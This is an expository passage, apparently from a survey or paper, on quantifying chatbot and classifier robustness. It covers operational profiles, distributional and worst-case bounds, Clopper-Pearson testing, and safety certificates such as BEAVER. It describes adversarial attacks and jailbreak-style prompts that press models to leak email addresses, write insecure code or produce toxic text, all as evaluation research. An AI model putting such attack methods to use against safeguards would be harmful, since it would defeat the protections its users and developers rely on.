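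Weighting by use also helps developers decide which faults to fix. Zhao cites a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of use, on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2. A manager with a limited budget should therefore fix the five-year fault first. But for an attacker who can trigger either fault at will, the 5,000-year fault is just as useful, and it is more likely to still be there because the manager gave it lower priority.

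A profile that lists only types of task is too coarse for a chatbot. Zhao describes an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format, but not its meaning, shifted the accuracy of the language model LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. A complete set of weights therefore needs to cover both how often each task occurs and how often users express it in each way. Developers rarely have good data on how users express tasks, because records of use are patchy, privacy rules limit what developers can collect, and some groups of users are small. Zhao suggests working with a range of plausible profiles where exact frequencies would be guesswork.

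An operational profile rests on the assumption that people choose inputs for their own purposes and not because the software fails on them. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues model tasks as independent random draws from the profile. They distinguish reliability, which one can study in a benign environment, from security, which requires analysing a malicious actor. Zhao makes the same distinction because attackers can adapt their inputs to the defences.

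A profile can include attackers as one group of users, as the traffic log of the invented chatbot did. It then records how often they came and what they tried, but not what they will try after the developer blocks those attempts. *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, an early attempt to apply reliability methods to security, treated a security breach as analogous to a system failure. The paper described the work as "somewhat tentative" and left important questions open.

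### Weights that nobody knows

Engineers in another tradition study what happens when a single input changes slightly. An image classifier, for example, may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it after small changes to the pixels, called a perturbation. Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the label stays correct under a random perturbation of limited size.

That chance again depends on weights, this time over perturbations. The usual definition, as set out in *Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025), gives equal weight to every perturbation within the limit. It also includes a tolerance, the largest share of failures that still counts as robust, and Mu and Lim point out that this number needs its own justification. In *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, Zhao (2025) recommends taking the perturbation weights from the operational profile. For instance, a camera on a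 vibrating machine should be tested on the sort of blur that vibration causes.

Often nobody knows the right weights. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define a set of admissible distributions instead of assuming one, and report the lowest probabilistic robustness that any of them produces. They estimate this minimum by searching a flexible family of distributions for the one under which the classifier does worst.

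One test used ResNet18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. A perturbation could change each colour value by up to 16 steps on a scale of 255. On photographs it had labelled correctly before any change, the classifier kept the right label under 97.2% of perturbations when all had equal weight, 95.3% when they followed a bell curve, and 76.3% under the worst distribution that the search found. A standard program that looks for a damaging perturbation of each photograph left only 3.1% of the labels correct, and a stronger suite of such programs left none.

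The gap between 76.3% and zero comes from the limits on the set of distributions. Wang and colleagues prove that their measure lies between worst-case robustness and ordinary probabilistic robustness, and that it equals worst-case robustness if the set is unrestricted, because the set then includes distributions that put all their weight on one perturbation. The contextualist faces the same dilemma, because if any weighting is allowed, a proportion close to 100% requires success in nearly every case. Here, the classifier would have to withstand every permitted perturbation of nearly every photograph.

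The estimate can also be too high even for the set of distributions it covers, since the search may miss the worst one. As Wang and colleagues enlarged the family from 3 to 7 to 12 components, the estimate fell from 78.6% to 76.3% to 73.1%. With seven components, the estimate was 73.3% for distributions that did not depend on the photograph and 84.2% for distributions that could. But the second set includes the first, so its true minimum cannot be higher, and the search must have missed it by at least about 11 points. The method gives a more cautious figure than a guess at the noise does, but not a guaranteed lower bound.

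Wang and colleagues recommend the measure for background noise, vibrating sensors and "even unsophisticated random attacks". In all of these, something unknown picks the distribution and chance picks the case. An attacker who examines one photograph and chooses one perturbation for it does not fit that description. (Bounds that hold across a whole set of weightings are still valuable when the weights drift and nobody is aiming at the weak spots.)

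### What a claim has to state

Zhao's paper includes a sample record for an imaginary customer-support chatbot. The record names the customers, defines one case as a single billing dispute from start to finish, and specifies which outcomes count as failures. It also identifies the versions of the service and the operational profile, sets a review date, and lists changes that would require a new assessment, such as new users or new scoring rules. Most of this also applies to a claim about refusals. The reader needs to know the set of cases, their weights, and the source and date of those weights.

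When an adversary chooses the inputs, a claim must also include who could change the weights. For example, it might read: "Version 3 of this chatbot complied with 0.1% of the harmful requests that adult customers in Britain sent between January and March 2026. Each request is weighted by how often it occurred in our logs. Anyone with an account can change these weights by sending different requests."

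A school that plans to give its pupils access can see from the first sentence that the figure is based on other people's requests, and can ask for a test on requests like its pupils' own. The last sentence matters most to a reader who is worried about attackers. If a factory's image classifier receives images only from the company's own cameras, and outsiders cannot reach them, the weights on different inputs will shift only when the equipment or lighting changes, so an average over typical noise is a sensible forecast. With a public chatbot, the weights can also shift because attackers choose what to send.

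## Choosing between average-case, distributional and worst-case robustness

A developer who cannot predict the weights on the inputs can still calculate the highest failure rate that any weights in a stated set would produce. The same formula covers the main notions of robustness, which differ mostly in how large that set is.

### One formula, several sets of weights

Let f(x) be the chance that the system fails in case x, and let E_Q[f] be the average of f under a case distribution Q, which is the failure rate with those weights. Now let U be a set of case distributions. The formula is:

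R(U) = the largest value of E_Q[f] for any Q in U.

Average-case robustness means a low R(U) when U contains just one distribution, such as last month's traffic. R(U) is then the ordinary failure rate p. For distributional robustness, U is the neighbourhood of all distributions within a stated distance of a reference distribution P. For worst-case robustness, U contains every distribution on a stated set of cases, so R(U) is the highest f(x) in the set. A worst-case claim requires this value to be zero or below some tiny limit.

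R(U) never falls as U grows. A worst-case claim therefore implies every distributional claim about the same cases, and a distributional claim implies the average-case claim about its own reference distribution, but neither implication holds in reverse.

Probabilistic robustness adds a pass mark for each input. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022), a classifier passes the test for a photograph if it mislabels no more than a share ρ of the photograph's small perturbations, drawn from a given distribution. The paper's main score, ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of photographs for which the classifier passes. For a chatbot, a tester might write 1,000 rewordings of each of 1,000 harmful requests. With ρ at 1%, a request passes if no more than ten of its rewordings get a harmful answer.

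This is machine learning's version of a disposition that mostly manifests. The tolerance puts a number on PROP's "suitable proportion". If that tolerance allows five failures, a request passes whether five of its rewordings elicit unsafe behaviour or none do. Even a tolerance of zero can fall short of worst-case robustness. If the perturbations form a continuum, a single failing point has probability zero, and Robey and colleagues note that their measure may ignore it.

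The table below shows the results for the uniform chatbot and the weak-spot chatbot, which both have a failure rate of 0.1% across 1,000 equally weighted requests. In the row on probabilistic robustness, the 1,000 requests are rewordings of a single request.

| Notion | Weights allowed | Uniform chatbot | Weak-spot chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case | Equal weights only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Probabilistic, ρ = 1% | Equal weights only | Pass | Pass |
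| Distributional | No request more than 50 times likelier | 0.1% | 5% |
| Worst-case | Any weights on the 1,000 requests | 0.1% | 100% |

These figures describe a single attempt, and an attacker can make many.

### How far a rate of 0.1% stretches

Suppose a developer has measured a failure rate of p = 0.1% under P and wants an upper bound on the failure rate under another distribution Q. The calculations below assume that each case either always fails or never does, as with the weak-spot chatbot, because this gives an adversary the most to gain from reweighting the cases.

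The simplest limit on Q is that no case is more than r times as likely under Q as under P. The failing cases have total probability p under P, so their total under Q is at most r × p. With r = 50, the ceiling is 50 × 0.1% = 5%. Q reaches this ceiling when it makes every failing case 50 times as likely and every other case slightly less likely. At r = 1,000 the ceiling is 100%, so the developer has no guarantee.

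This 5% is also a conditional value-at-risk, a measure used in finance and risk-averse machine learning. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) explains that conditional value-at-risk at level α is roughly the average loss in the worst share α of outcomes. The worst 2% of the weak-spot chatbot's 1,000 requests are 20 requests, one of which fails, so the average is 1 in 20, or 5%. The two calculations agree because conditional value-at-risk is also the expected loss under the worst distribution that makes no outcome more than 1/α times as likely as before, as *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains. So r = 1/α, and the average over the worst 2% is the expected loss under the worst distribution allowed by r = 50.

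The link also lets us interpret the tolerance ρ in terms of adversaries. Suppose exactly 1% of the perturbations of a photograph fool the classifier, so it barely passes at ρ = 1%. An adversary who can make perturbations up to 100 times more likely can raise the failure rate on that photograph to 100%.

Total variation distance is another way to measure how far Q is from P. It is the largest difference between any event's probabilities under P and Q. System failure is one such event, so if the distance is at most δ, the failure rate under Q is at most p + δ, where p is the failure rate under P. With p = 0.1% and δ = 0.05, this bound is 5.1%.

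The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the average of ln(Q(x)/P(x)), with the cases weighted by Q, and its unit is the nat. To find the ceiling, sort all the cases into two heaps, failing and safe. Only the total weight of each heap affects the failure rate, and the least costly way to enlarge the failing heap is to scale all its members by the same factor. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use a reduction of this kind to turn a problem about whole distributions into one about two outcomes. If the failing heap grows from p to q, the divergence is:

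q × ln(q/p) + (1 − q) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Setting this equal to 1 nat with p = 0.001 gives q of about 0.22, so a shift of 1 nat can raise a failure rate of 0.1% to about 22%. The jump is large because the divergence averages the logarithm of the change in each case's probability. The failing cases become about 220 times likelier and the rest lose only about a fifth of their probability, but the average logarithm is still 1. Improving the chatbot so that p falls a thousandfold, to one in a million, lowers the maximum failure rate at 1 nat only to just under 10%.

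An adversary who chooses only failing inputs has q = 1. The formula then reduces to ln(1/p), which is about 6.9 nats for p = 0.1%. Any neighbourhood that includes this adversary has a ceiling of 100% on the failure rate.

The table compares the measures on one shift, the launch in Brazil, where the Portuguese share of harmful requests rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes. The true failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%. The table adds a fourth measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages (Q(x)/P(x) − 1)² over the cases under P. A formula in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) implies that with a divergence of c, the failure rate is at most p + √(c × p × (1 − p)).

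| Measure | Size of this shift | Ceiling on the failure rate | Size at which the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest factor, r | 5 | 0.5% | 1,000 |
| Chi-squared divergence | 1.8 | 4.3% | 999 |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence | 0.51 nats | 13% | 6.9 nats |
| Total variation distance | 0.4 | 40.1% | 0.999 |

All four ceilings are correct, but one is 80 times another. Total variation measures only how much weight has moved, here 40%, so its ceiling must cover the case where all of that weight lands on failing cases. The factor r gives the exact answer here because the only failure was in Portuguese. A developer who expects the mix of known groups to change can therefore get a useful ceiling from r, if behaviour within each group stays the same.

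Such a ceiling can also be useful against some attackers. In the hypothetical traffic log from earlier, attacks were 0.01% of messages and the overall failure rate was about 0.003%. If someone sends only attacks, in the same mix as the log, each attack becomes 10,000 times as likely, and the ceiling is about 30%, not far above the true rate of 20%. But an attacker who sends only the logged attacks that worked succeeds every time, as does one who invents a new attack that always works. The new attack never appeared in the log, so no finite r covers it and its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the log is infinite.

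### Planning for the worst distribution

Operations researchers have studied such decisions since the 1950s. Distributionally robust optimisation chooses the decision that does best under the least favourable distribution in U. Kuhn and colleagues place it between two older methods. Stochastic programming assumes a known distribution and optimises the average. Robust optimisation uses no probabilities and optimises for the worst outcome in a set, which can be too cautious because it treats a very rare outcome the same as a common one.

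Herbert Scarf's pioneering 1958 paper was about a newsvendor who has to order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand. Later work, including a 2010 paper by Delage and Ye, also defined U by such summary statistics. But very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so these sets contain many distributions that are implausible given the data. In 2013 Ben-Tal and colleagues introduced sets of distributions close to a reference distribution, usually the one observed in past data. This version matches distributional robustness as defined here.

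Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, applied the idea to training models. Their method minimises the highest average loss under any distribution within a fixed divergence of the training data, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the data itself. They showed that this improves the model where its losses are highest, because only losses above a threshold count, and for many divergences larger losses count more than proportionally. Conditional value-at-risk is a limiting case. One motivation was speech recognition, which can work well on average but badly for people with minority accents. The method can protect such groups without needing data on who belongs to them.

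Kuhn and colleagues connect planning for the worst distribution, rather than a typical one, with ambiguity aversion, the preference for known risks over unknown ones. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the odds in the second urn may be just as good. The field calls the search for the worst distribution "nature's subproblem", as if nature were an opponent, although the weather and the demand for newspapers have no intent to cause harm. When an attacker chooses the inputs, the worst distribution becomes a forecast of what a capable one will send rather than a precaution.

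The methods that Duchi and Namkoong studied can reweight only cases that already have some weight. An earlier review, *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), uses the term "popping" for when a case with zero weight in the reference distribution gains weight in the worst-case distribution. Whether a set of distributions allows popping depends on the distance used to define the set. Sets based on the Kullback-Leibler divergence never allow it, and *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) argues that these sets leave out too many relevant distributions.

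The Wasserstein distance allows for requests that nobody has sent before. It treats a distribution as a heap of sand and measures the least work needed to reshape one heap into another, where work is the amount of sand moved times the distance it moves. Suppose the distance between two requests is the number of words that differ, and that turning any request the chatbot refuses into one that makes it fail takes at least ten changed words. If users change half a word per request on average, at most 0.5/10 = 5% of requests can become new failures. Added to the original 0.1%, this gives a failure rate of at most 5.1%.

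That ceiling assumes that no working request lies closer than ten words away, which a developer would rarely know for a chatbot, and that the attacker changes an average of half a word per request. An attacker who changes ten words in every request violates the second assumption, and the ceiling rises to 100%. *Distributionally Robust Optimization for Sequential Decision Making* (2018) points out that a Wasserstein neighbourhood of radius zero contains only the observed data, while one with a large enough radius contains every distribution on the possible cases. Choosing the radius therefore means choosing a point between average-case and worst-case robustness.

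### Guessing the size of the neighbourhood

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) distinguishes neighbourhoods that reflect a real shift from those that reflect only sampling error, the chance that a finite test sample misrepresents its source. The second kind shrinks as the sample grows, so a developer who doubles the number of test requests may report a smaller neighbourhood and a lower ceiling on the failure rate, even though the extra tests do nothing to limit what attackers can try. Readers should therefore check which kind of neighbourhood a claim of distributional robustness uses before relying on it.

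Duchi and Namkoong describe how to choose the divergence and radius for real shifts as an open question. They suggest dividing the available data into differing groups, for example by outcome, and picking a radius that works across them, which uses existing variation as a proxy for future shifts. Cauchois and colleagues also estimate a plausible shift from data, and call their method well motivated but heuristic.

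Some shift is likely even when people try to avoid it. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which Recht and others built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Published accuracies fell by more than 11% on ImageNet, one of the two benchmarks, and error rates rose by 50 to 100% across both. The ceiling r × p implies that if the error rate doubled, some images must have become at least twice as likely.

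Cauchois and colleagues designed their prediction ranges to handle shifts in the data, but they guarantee the stated accuracy only if the true shift is no larger than the guessed one. In a separate test of the standard method on nine data sets, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time often contained it less than 95% of the time after the data shifted along their main direction of variation.

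Underestimating or overestimating the shift in inputs can cause harm. Suppose the hypothetical developer plans for a shift of 0.1 nats and announces a failure-rate ceiling of 3.7%. If the true shift is 1 nat, the failure rate can reach 22%, and at 2 nats it can reach 39%. If the developer plans for 2 nats and the inputs don't shift, the announced ceiling is 39% for a system that fails 0.1% of the time, and a customer may turn down a product that would have served them well.

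When use changes gradually, past differences between months or between countries give some basis for guessing how different next year's inputs could be. An attacker, however, may choose inputs unlike any of that variation.

### What training for each notion buys and costs

A developer can also train a model for a chosen notion of robustness, and experiments with image classifiers show how much the results differ. Robey and colleagues compared three kinds of training on CIFAR-10, allowing perturbations of up to 8 steps on the 255-step colour scale. Ordinary training uses unaltered photographs. Adversarial training uses the most damaging perturbations a search program can find. Their own method draws random perturbations and minimises the conditional value-at-risk of the loss, so it concentrates on the worst of the draws. The table gives percentages of test photographs.

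| Training | Correct, unperturbed | Correct under random perturbations | ProbAcc at ρ = 1% | Correct under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 91.31 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Adversarial | 84.38 | 84.15 | 82.32 | 47.07 |
| Probabilistic | 93.82 | 93.77 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

Compared with ordinary training, the probabilistic method lowers ordinary accuracy by about half a point and raises ProbAcc by more than nine points, but it does no better under attack. Adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy by ten points and raises accuracy under attack from about 1% to 47%. The loss of ordinary accuracy varies with the task. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by only 0.2 points, and 94% of answers were correct under attack, compared with 26% for the probabilistic method.

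Robey and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why tolerating a small share of failures reduces accuracy so little. They analysed a simple problem in which a linear classifier separates two bell-shaped clusters of data points. The accuracy lost to robustness shrinks towards zero as the number of dimensions grows if the classifier may ignore a fixed share of perturbations, however small, but not if it must withstand all of them.

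A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and a random perturbation spreads its effect over all of them. In 99% of draws, a random perturbation of the maximum length ε moves the photograph towards the classifier's boundary by no more than about 4% of ε, whereas an adversary can move it the full ε in that direction. A classifier that has to withstand only 99% of random perturbations therefore needs a far smaller safety margin than one that has to withstand all perturbations. The smaller margin lets it keep more of its accuracy but leaves it vulnerable to an adversary.

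A later benchmark, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), favoured adversarial training instead. It compared 13 training methods in 229 models and found that adversarial training generally improved probabilistic robustness too, without a separate method. Methods that aimed at probabilistic robustness through random perturbations left accuracy close to zero under strong attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training had a ProbAcc of 98.01% at a tolerance of 1%, against 92.56% for the method of Robey and colleagues. It also took 30 seconds per pass through the training data instead of 61, although Robey and colleagues had described their method as needing considerably less computation than adversarial training.

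The two papers' ProbAcc results conflict largely because they use different denominators. Robey and colleagues counted all test photographs. The benchmark counts only those that the classifier labels correctly before any perturbation, because its paper argues that staying wrong under noise is not robustness. It also describes the original code as inconsistent on this point. Converting the figures removes most of the conflict. Dividing each ProbAcc in the table above by the accuracy on unperturbed photographs gives roughly 98% for adversarial training and 94% for the probabilistic method, the same order as in the benchmark. Multiplying the benchmark's figures by accuracy gives 82% for adversarial training, 83% for the probabilistic method and 85% for ordinary training.

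Adversarial training is therefore the better choice for someone who wants to know whether a correct label will survive noise. That reason doesn't apply if the concern is how often the system gives a dependable right answer, because adversarially trained systems get more photographs wrong even without noise. Anyone making a safety claim about refusals must likewise decide whether to include requests that the chatbot already answers harmfully in their plainest form, which an attacker would certainly count.

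More recent work still finds a trade-off between robustness to heavy noise and robustness to attack. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) changes adversarial training so that the most extreme perturbations count for less. In a test with a large network, WRN-50-2, on CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 categories, the chance of keeping the right label at the highest noise level rose from 58.99% with standard adversarial training to 67.12%. Accuracy under a standard attack fell from 24.04% to 17.26%, and accuracy on unperturbed photographs barely changed. The gain came mainly under heavy noise, since the two methods were almost equal at the lowest noise level, at 92.28% and 92.06%.

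In the same experiment, MART, an older adversarial training method, came close to the new method under heavy noise, at 66.51%, and kept 24.67% accuracy under attack. However, its accuracy on unperturbed photographs was about seven points lower. No method in the comparison was best on all three measures.

Training for a neighbourhood of distributions also has drawbacks. Duchi and Namkoong found that it usually improved results on hard cases and small groups but somewhat reduced average performance. It can also need much more data. Ordinary statistical error falls with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times the data. With one family of divergences, the rate gets worse as the neighbourhoods become more inclusive, and at one intermediate setting halving the error takes about eight times the data. Duchi and Namkoong proved that no method can do substantially better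 in general.

### Does anyone need the worst case?

Zhao, who also worked on the benchmark and on probabilistic adversarial training, argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary, especially for large models in benign environments. On this view, safety and reliability depend on keeping risk below an acceptable threshold, which need not be zero. Zhao separates reliability from security and treats adversarial robustness as part of security.

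Engineering practice supports this position. Safety standards set acceptable levels of risk according to how critical a system is. For equipment that acts only on demand, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, engineers estimate the probability that it fails when called on, and plants are built even though that probability is above zero. Worst-case scores can also be uninformative. An ordinary classifier and one trained on random noise both score about 0% under strong attack, so the scores would not help a factory manager choose between them, even though the second is much more dependable on a vibrating machine.

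Worst-case robustness is also hard to measure in practice. Mu and Lim point out that even a small image of a handwritten digit can have more than 10^200 neighbours within the permitted perturbations, far too many to check. Testers run attacks instead, so the score depends on how good the attacks are. Mu and Lim also criticise probabilistic robustness, because in practice it needs a confidence level as well as a tolerance, which makes the result even harder to interpret.

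A public system's environment can't be assumed benign, because anyone can open an account. Restricting who can use the system may not be enough either, since an assistant that only a company's employees can use still receives input from strangers if it reads incoming email. Anyone who relies on an average therefore needs evidence about who can supply the inputs and what they want.

Zhao can accept most of this. If a public chatbot needs a security analysis, worst-case robustness has a place in it. But the reply does undermine any attempt to keep security out of a safety claim. When an attacker obtains instructions for a weapon, security has failed, and the weapon can injure people just as badly as an accidental fault could.

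How much weight to give the worst case also depends on the harm. If a shop's chatbot is occasionally rude, the damage is roughly proportional to the number of rude answers. The shop can set a limit on the average rate of rude answers, allow for some change in its customers, and accept that someone who tries hard enough will get a rude answer to post online. With instructions for a weapon, one success may be enough, because the person who gets the answer can share it with everyone else. The developer therefore needs a limit on what the most capable attacker can obtain.

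## Measuring the rate on randomly drawn cases

Testing on randomly drawn cases can put an upper bound on the average failure rate, at a stated level of confidence. That bound does not apply to a capable attacker, who does not pick inputs at random.

### From a count to a ceiling

Suppose the developer draws 3,000 harmful requests at random from the traffic the chatbot will face, and the chatbot refuses them all. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of 3,000 refusals in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. At a rate of 0.2%, the chance would be about 0.25%. This result is therefore good evidence against rates much above 0.1%, but it cannot distinguish a rate of 0.01% from zero.

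C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson turned this reasoning into a general method in 1934. After x failures in n tests, the one-sided 95% ceiling is the rate u at which the chance of x failures or fewer is exactly 5%. With no failures, the equation is:

(1 − u)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so u is very close to 3/n. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and for 3,000 clean tests it gives 0.1%. With one failure, the equation needs a second term for the chance of exactly one failure:

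(1 − u)^n + n × u × (1 − u)^(n − 1) = 0.05.

For n = 1,000 the solution is about 0.47%, which the earlier ceiling of 0.5% rounded up.

The two-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson interval has a lower and an upper bound, and it splits the 5% chance of error equally between them. One failure in 1,000 cases gives an interval from 0.0025% to 0.56%. The one-sided upper bound for the same result is 0.47%, so two published upper bounds are directly comparable only if both are one-sided or both are two-sided.

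Lower ceilings on the failure rate require more tests. A ceiling of 0.01% takes 30,000 tests without a failure, and a ceiling of one in a million takes 3 million. Even a system whose true failure rate is below the ceiling will often fail during testing. For example, a chatbot with a true failure rate of 0.05% has only a 22% chance of getting through the 3,000 tests for a 0.1% ceiling without a failure. If it fails once, the developer needs about 4,700 tests in total to claim that ceiling.

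The method assumes the draws are independent. If a tester draws 300 requests and writes ten rewordings of each, and the chatbot treats all ten alike, the 3,000 results carry no more information than 300 would. If the test finds no failures, the ceiling on the failure rate is then 1%.

It also assumes that the developer did not use the sample to improve the chatbot. Suppose the developer trains the chatbot to refuse the one request it failed, then reruns the same 1,000 requests and sees no failures. The rule of three would give a ceiling of 0.3%, but that figure is invalid because the developer used the test to train the chatbot. To get a valid ceiling, the developer would need to test the chatbot on new requests.

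Choosing among versions causes a similar problem. If 20 versions of a chatbot all have a true failure rate of 0.1%, and each is tested on its own 3,000 requests, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes without a failure. A developer who publishes only the best result will therefore usually report a clean test that came from luck. One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of error among the 20 versions, which raises the ceiling on the failure rate after a clean test from 0.1% to 0.2%.

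When these conditions hold, the developer can write: "With 95% confidence, this version complies with fewer than 0.1% of harmful requests drawn the same way as our sample, when each is sent once." The claim does not cover traffic with a different mix of requests, people who try repeatedly, or anyone who chooses requests because they work.

### Bounds for a single prompt

A chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test can sample answers, prompts or both. Suppose a tester draws 30 prompts at random, sends each one 100 times and gets 3,000 safe answers. The average failure rate on those 30 prompts is probably below 0.1%. But because the tester drew only 30 prompts, prompts that always fail could still make up almost 10% of the traffic. A certificate is a proved bound on failures, together with the cases and confidence level it covers. Researchers have recently proposed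 several certificates for language models, which differ in what they treat as random.

In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) fixed one prompt, so only the answer was random. They first sampled answers and computed Clopper-Pearson intervals for the rate of harmful ones. Each interval used 1,000 generated tokens, enough for between 11 and 95 answers, judging by the intervals' widths. None of the sampled answers was harmful, so the lower bounds were all zero. The upper bounds ranged from 3.8% to 28.4%.

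Their own method finds higher minimums for the chance of harm. It treats the possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds one token and has a known probability. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to end in harm and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. For the prompt and settings tested, the true chance of harm must be at least this total, because any undiscovered harmful answers would only add to it.

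The lower bounds on the chance of a harmful answer were tiny, the highest being about one in 750,000, for Llama 3.2 3B. For another prompt to the same model, the two methods together put the chance between about 4 in 10 million and 5 in 100. A lower bound above zero proves that the model can give a harmful answer to that prompt, which is the potentiality that Vetter's view of dispositions describes. But no lower bound, whatever its value, can show that the model is safe.

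*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the chance of a bad answer from above and below without sampling any answers. Its program repeatedly takes the most probable answer it has not yet resolved. If that answer is unfinished, the program runs the model once to get the probability of every possible next token. If the answer is complete, a fixed rule labels it safe or unsafe. The program stops when every unresolved answer is less probable than a chosen tolerance.

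They illustrate this with a toy model that receives a request to list the files in a folder and replies with a computer command. The rule forbids commands that delete files, change permissions or read a system file of user accounts. With a tolerance of 8%, the program runs the model eight times and reaches this point:

| Answer | Probability | Label |
|---|---|---|
| List all files, including hidden ones | 30% | Safe |
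| List only the visible files | 18% | Safe |
| Print the location of the home folder | 10% | Safe |
| Delete the home folder | 9% | Unsafe |
| All other answers | 33% | Unresolved |

The answers found to be safe have a total probability of 58%. If every unresolved answer turned out to be safe, the total would be 91%, so the chance of a bad answer is between 9% and 42%. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky when that chance is above 10%, so these bounds don't settle whether this prompt is risky. If the program had rejected answers as soon as they contained a forbidden command, the chance of a safe answer would have been at most 83%, and the prompt would have counted as risky.

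These bounds are deterministic, so they need no confidence level. But computing them requires the model's token probabilities, which outsiders can get only for models with public weights. The method also works best for short answers, because the number of possible answers grows very quickly with length. In the experiments, answers had at most 16 or 32 tokens, and checking one prompt took about two minutes on two of the three tasks.

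Wadhwa and colleagues also compared BEAVER with their own implementation of Nazeri and colleagues' method, using 50 prompts from each of two tasks and similar computing budgets. On Gemma-3-12B, BEAVER certified 47 of the 50 toxicity prompts as risky, and the other method certified 20. The gap was smaller in the other three comparisons.

### Bounds over many prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues randomly drew 300 prompts for each task and ran BEAVER on each one to draw conclusions about the whole distribution of prompts. Every prompt combined an ordinary test request with a randomly assembled set of instructions that pressed the model to comply. The tasks tested whether a model would reveal leaked email addresses, write insecure code or produce toxic text. BEAVER's bounds for each prompt cover all possible answers. The table gives the lower end of each 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, as a percentage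 of the prompts in the distribution.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 45.2 | 29.0 | 13.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.6 | 33.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48.2 | 34.4 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.5 | 27.1 | 25.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 44.5 | 45.9 | 89.5 |

For example, at least 29.0% of the insecure-code prompts are risky for Qwen3-4B. This is a lower bound because it counts the 143 open prompts, out of 300, as not risky. BEAVER certified 54 of the 300 as safe, which by the Clopper-Pearson method implies that at least 13.8% of the distribution is safe. The risky share is therefore between 29.0% and 86.2%, a wide range even after testing 300 prompts with a good deal of computation.

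"Safe" is also a weak label in these results, since it allows up to a 10% chance of a bad answer. A developer aiming for a 0.1% failure rate would need a much stricter threshold, and many more prompts would probably remain undecided.

In *Lumos*, Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe a programming language for defining a distribution of prompts and drawing independent samples from it. In one experiment, they drew 200 simulated road scenes for each of several driving questions and tested two models that read images. The models always chose the most likely next word, so only the scenes were random. When the question was whether a right turn was possible, the 95% interval for Qwen2-VL's rate of correct answers was 78% to 88% in clear weather and 3% to 10% in heavy rain. The correct answer was always yes, so the errors were refusals to make a turn that was possible. A single rate for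 both weather conditions would have hidden the difference.

In a second experiment, Chaudhary and colleagues used BEAVER within Lumos to test for leaks of private email addresses, with 50 prompts for each of ten tasks. On average, the chance of a safe answer was between 52% and 76% for Qwen3-4B and between 39% and 90% for Llama 3.2 3B. When they instead sampled one answer per prompt, the interval was 94% to 99% for both models.

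The two approaches should agree if they use the same distribution of answers, because both estimate the average chance of a safe answer. Chaudhary and colleagues explain that the sampled answers were generated with the models' default settings, which determine how a model picks each word from its probabilities, whereas BEAVER considers all possible answers. A certificate therefore covers a model together with its settings, and an upper bound computed under the default settings may not hold for someone who can change them.

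In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) treat both prompts and answers as random. A second model, called a guardrail, scores each statement for harm as the main model writes, and the system goes back and rewrites statements that score badly. They prove that the guardrail's scores on a set of sample prompts give a ceiling on the average score for new prompts from the same source. If 100 prompts had an average score of 5%, the ceiling at 95% confidence would be about 12%. If every score were zero, the formula would reduce to the rule of three.

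In tests with two Llama-3.1 models on two public sets of harmful requests, every configuration certified for a limit of 10% had an average score below 10%. The method divides the permitted chance of error among the configurations it compares, as the developer with 20 versions should have done. The paper gives neither the number of sample prompts nor the confidence level behind its plotted ceilings, so a reader cannot recompute them. The theorem's proof limits only the average risk, not the risk of each answer, so a tenth of the prompts could produce harm every time within an average of 10%.

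### When the judge is wrong

All these certificates depend on a rule or a model to decide which answers count as harmful, so they bound the rate at which answers are judged harmful. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee depends heavily on the quality of the guardrail. Their design makes this dependence stronger, because the same guardrail both steers the answers and scores them. If it overlooks some kind of harm, the system will neither rewrite those answers nor count them as harmful.

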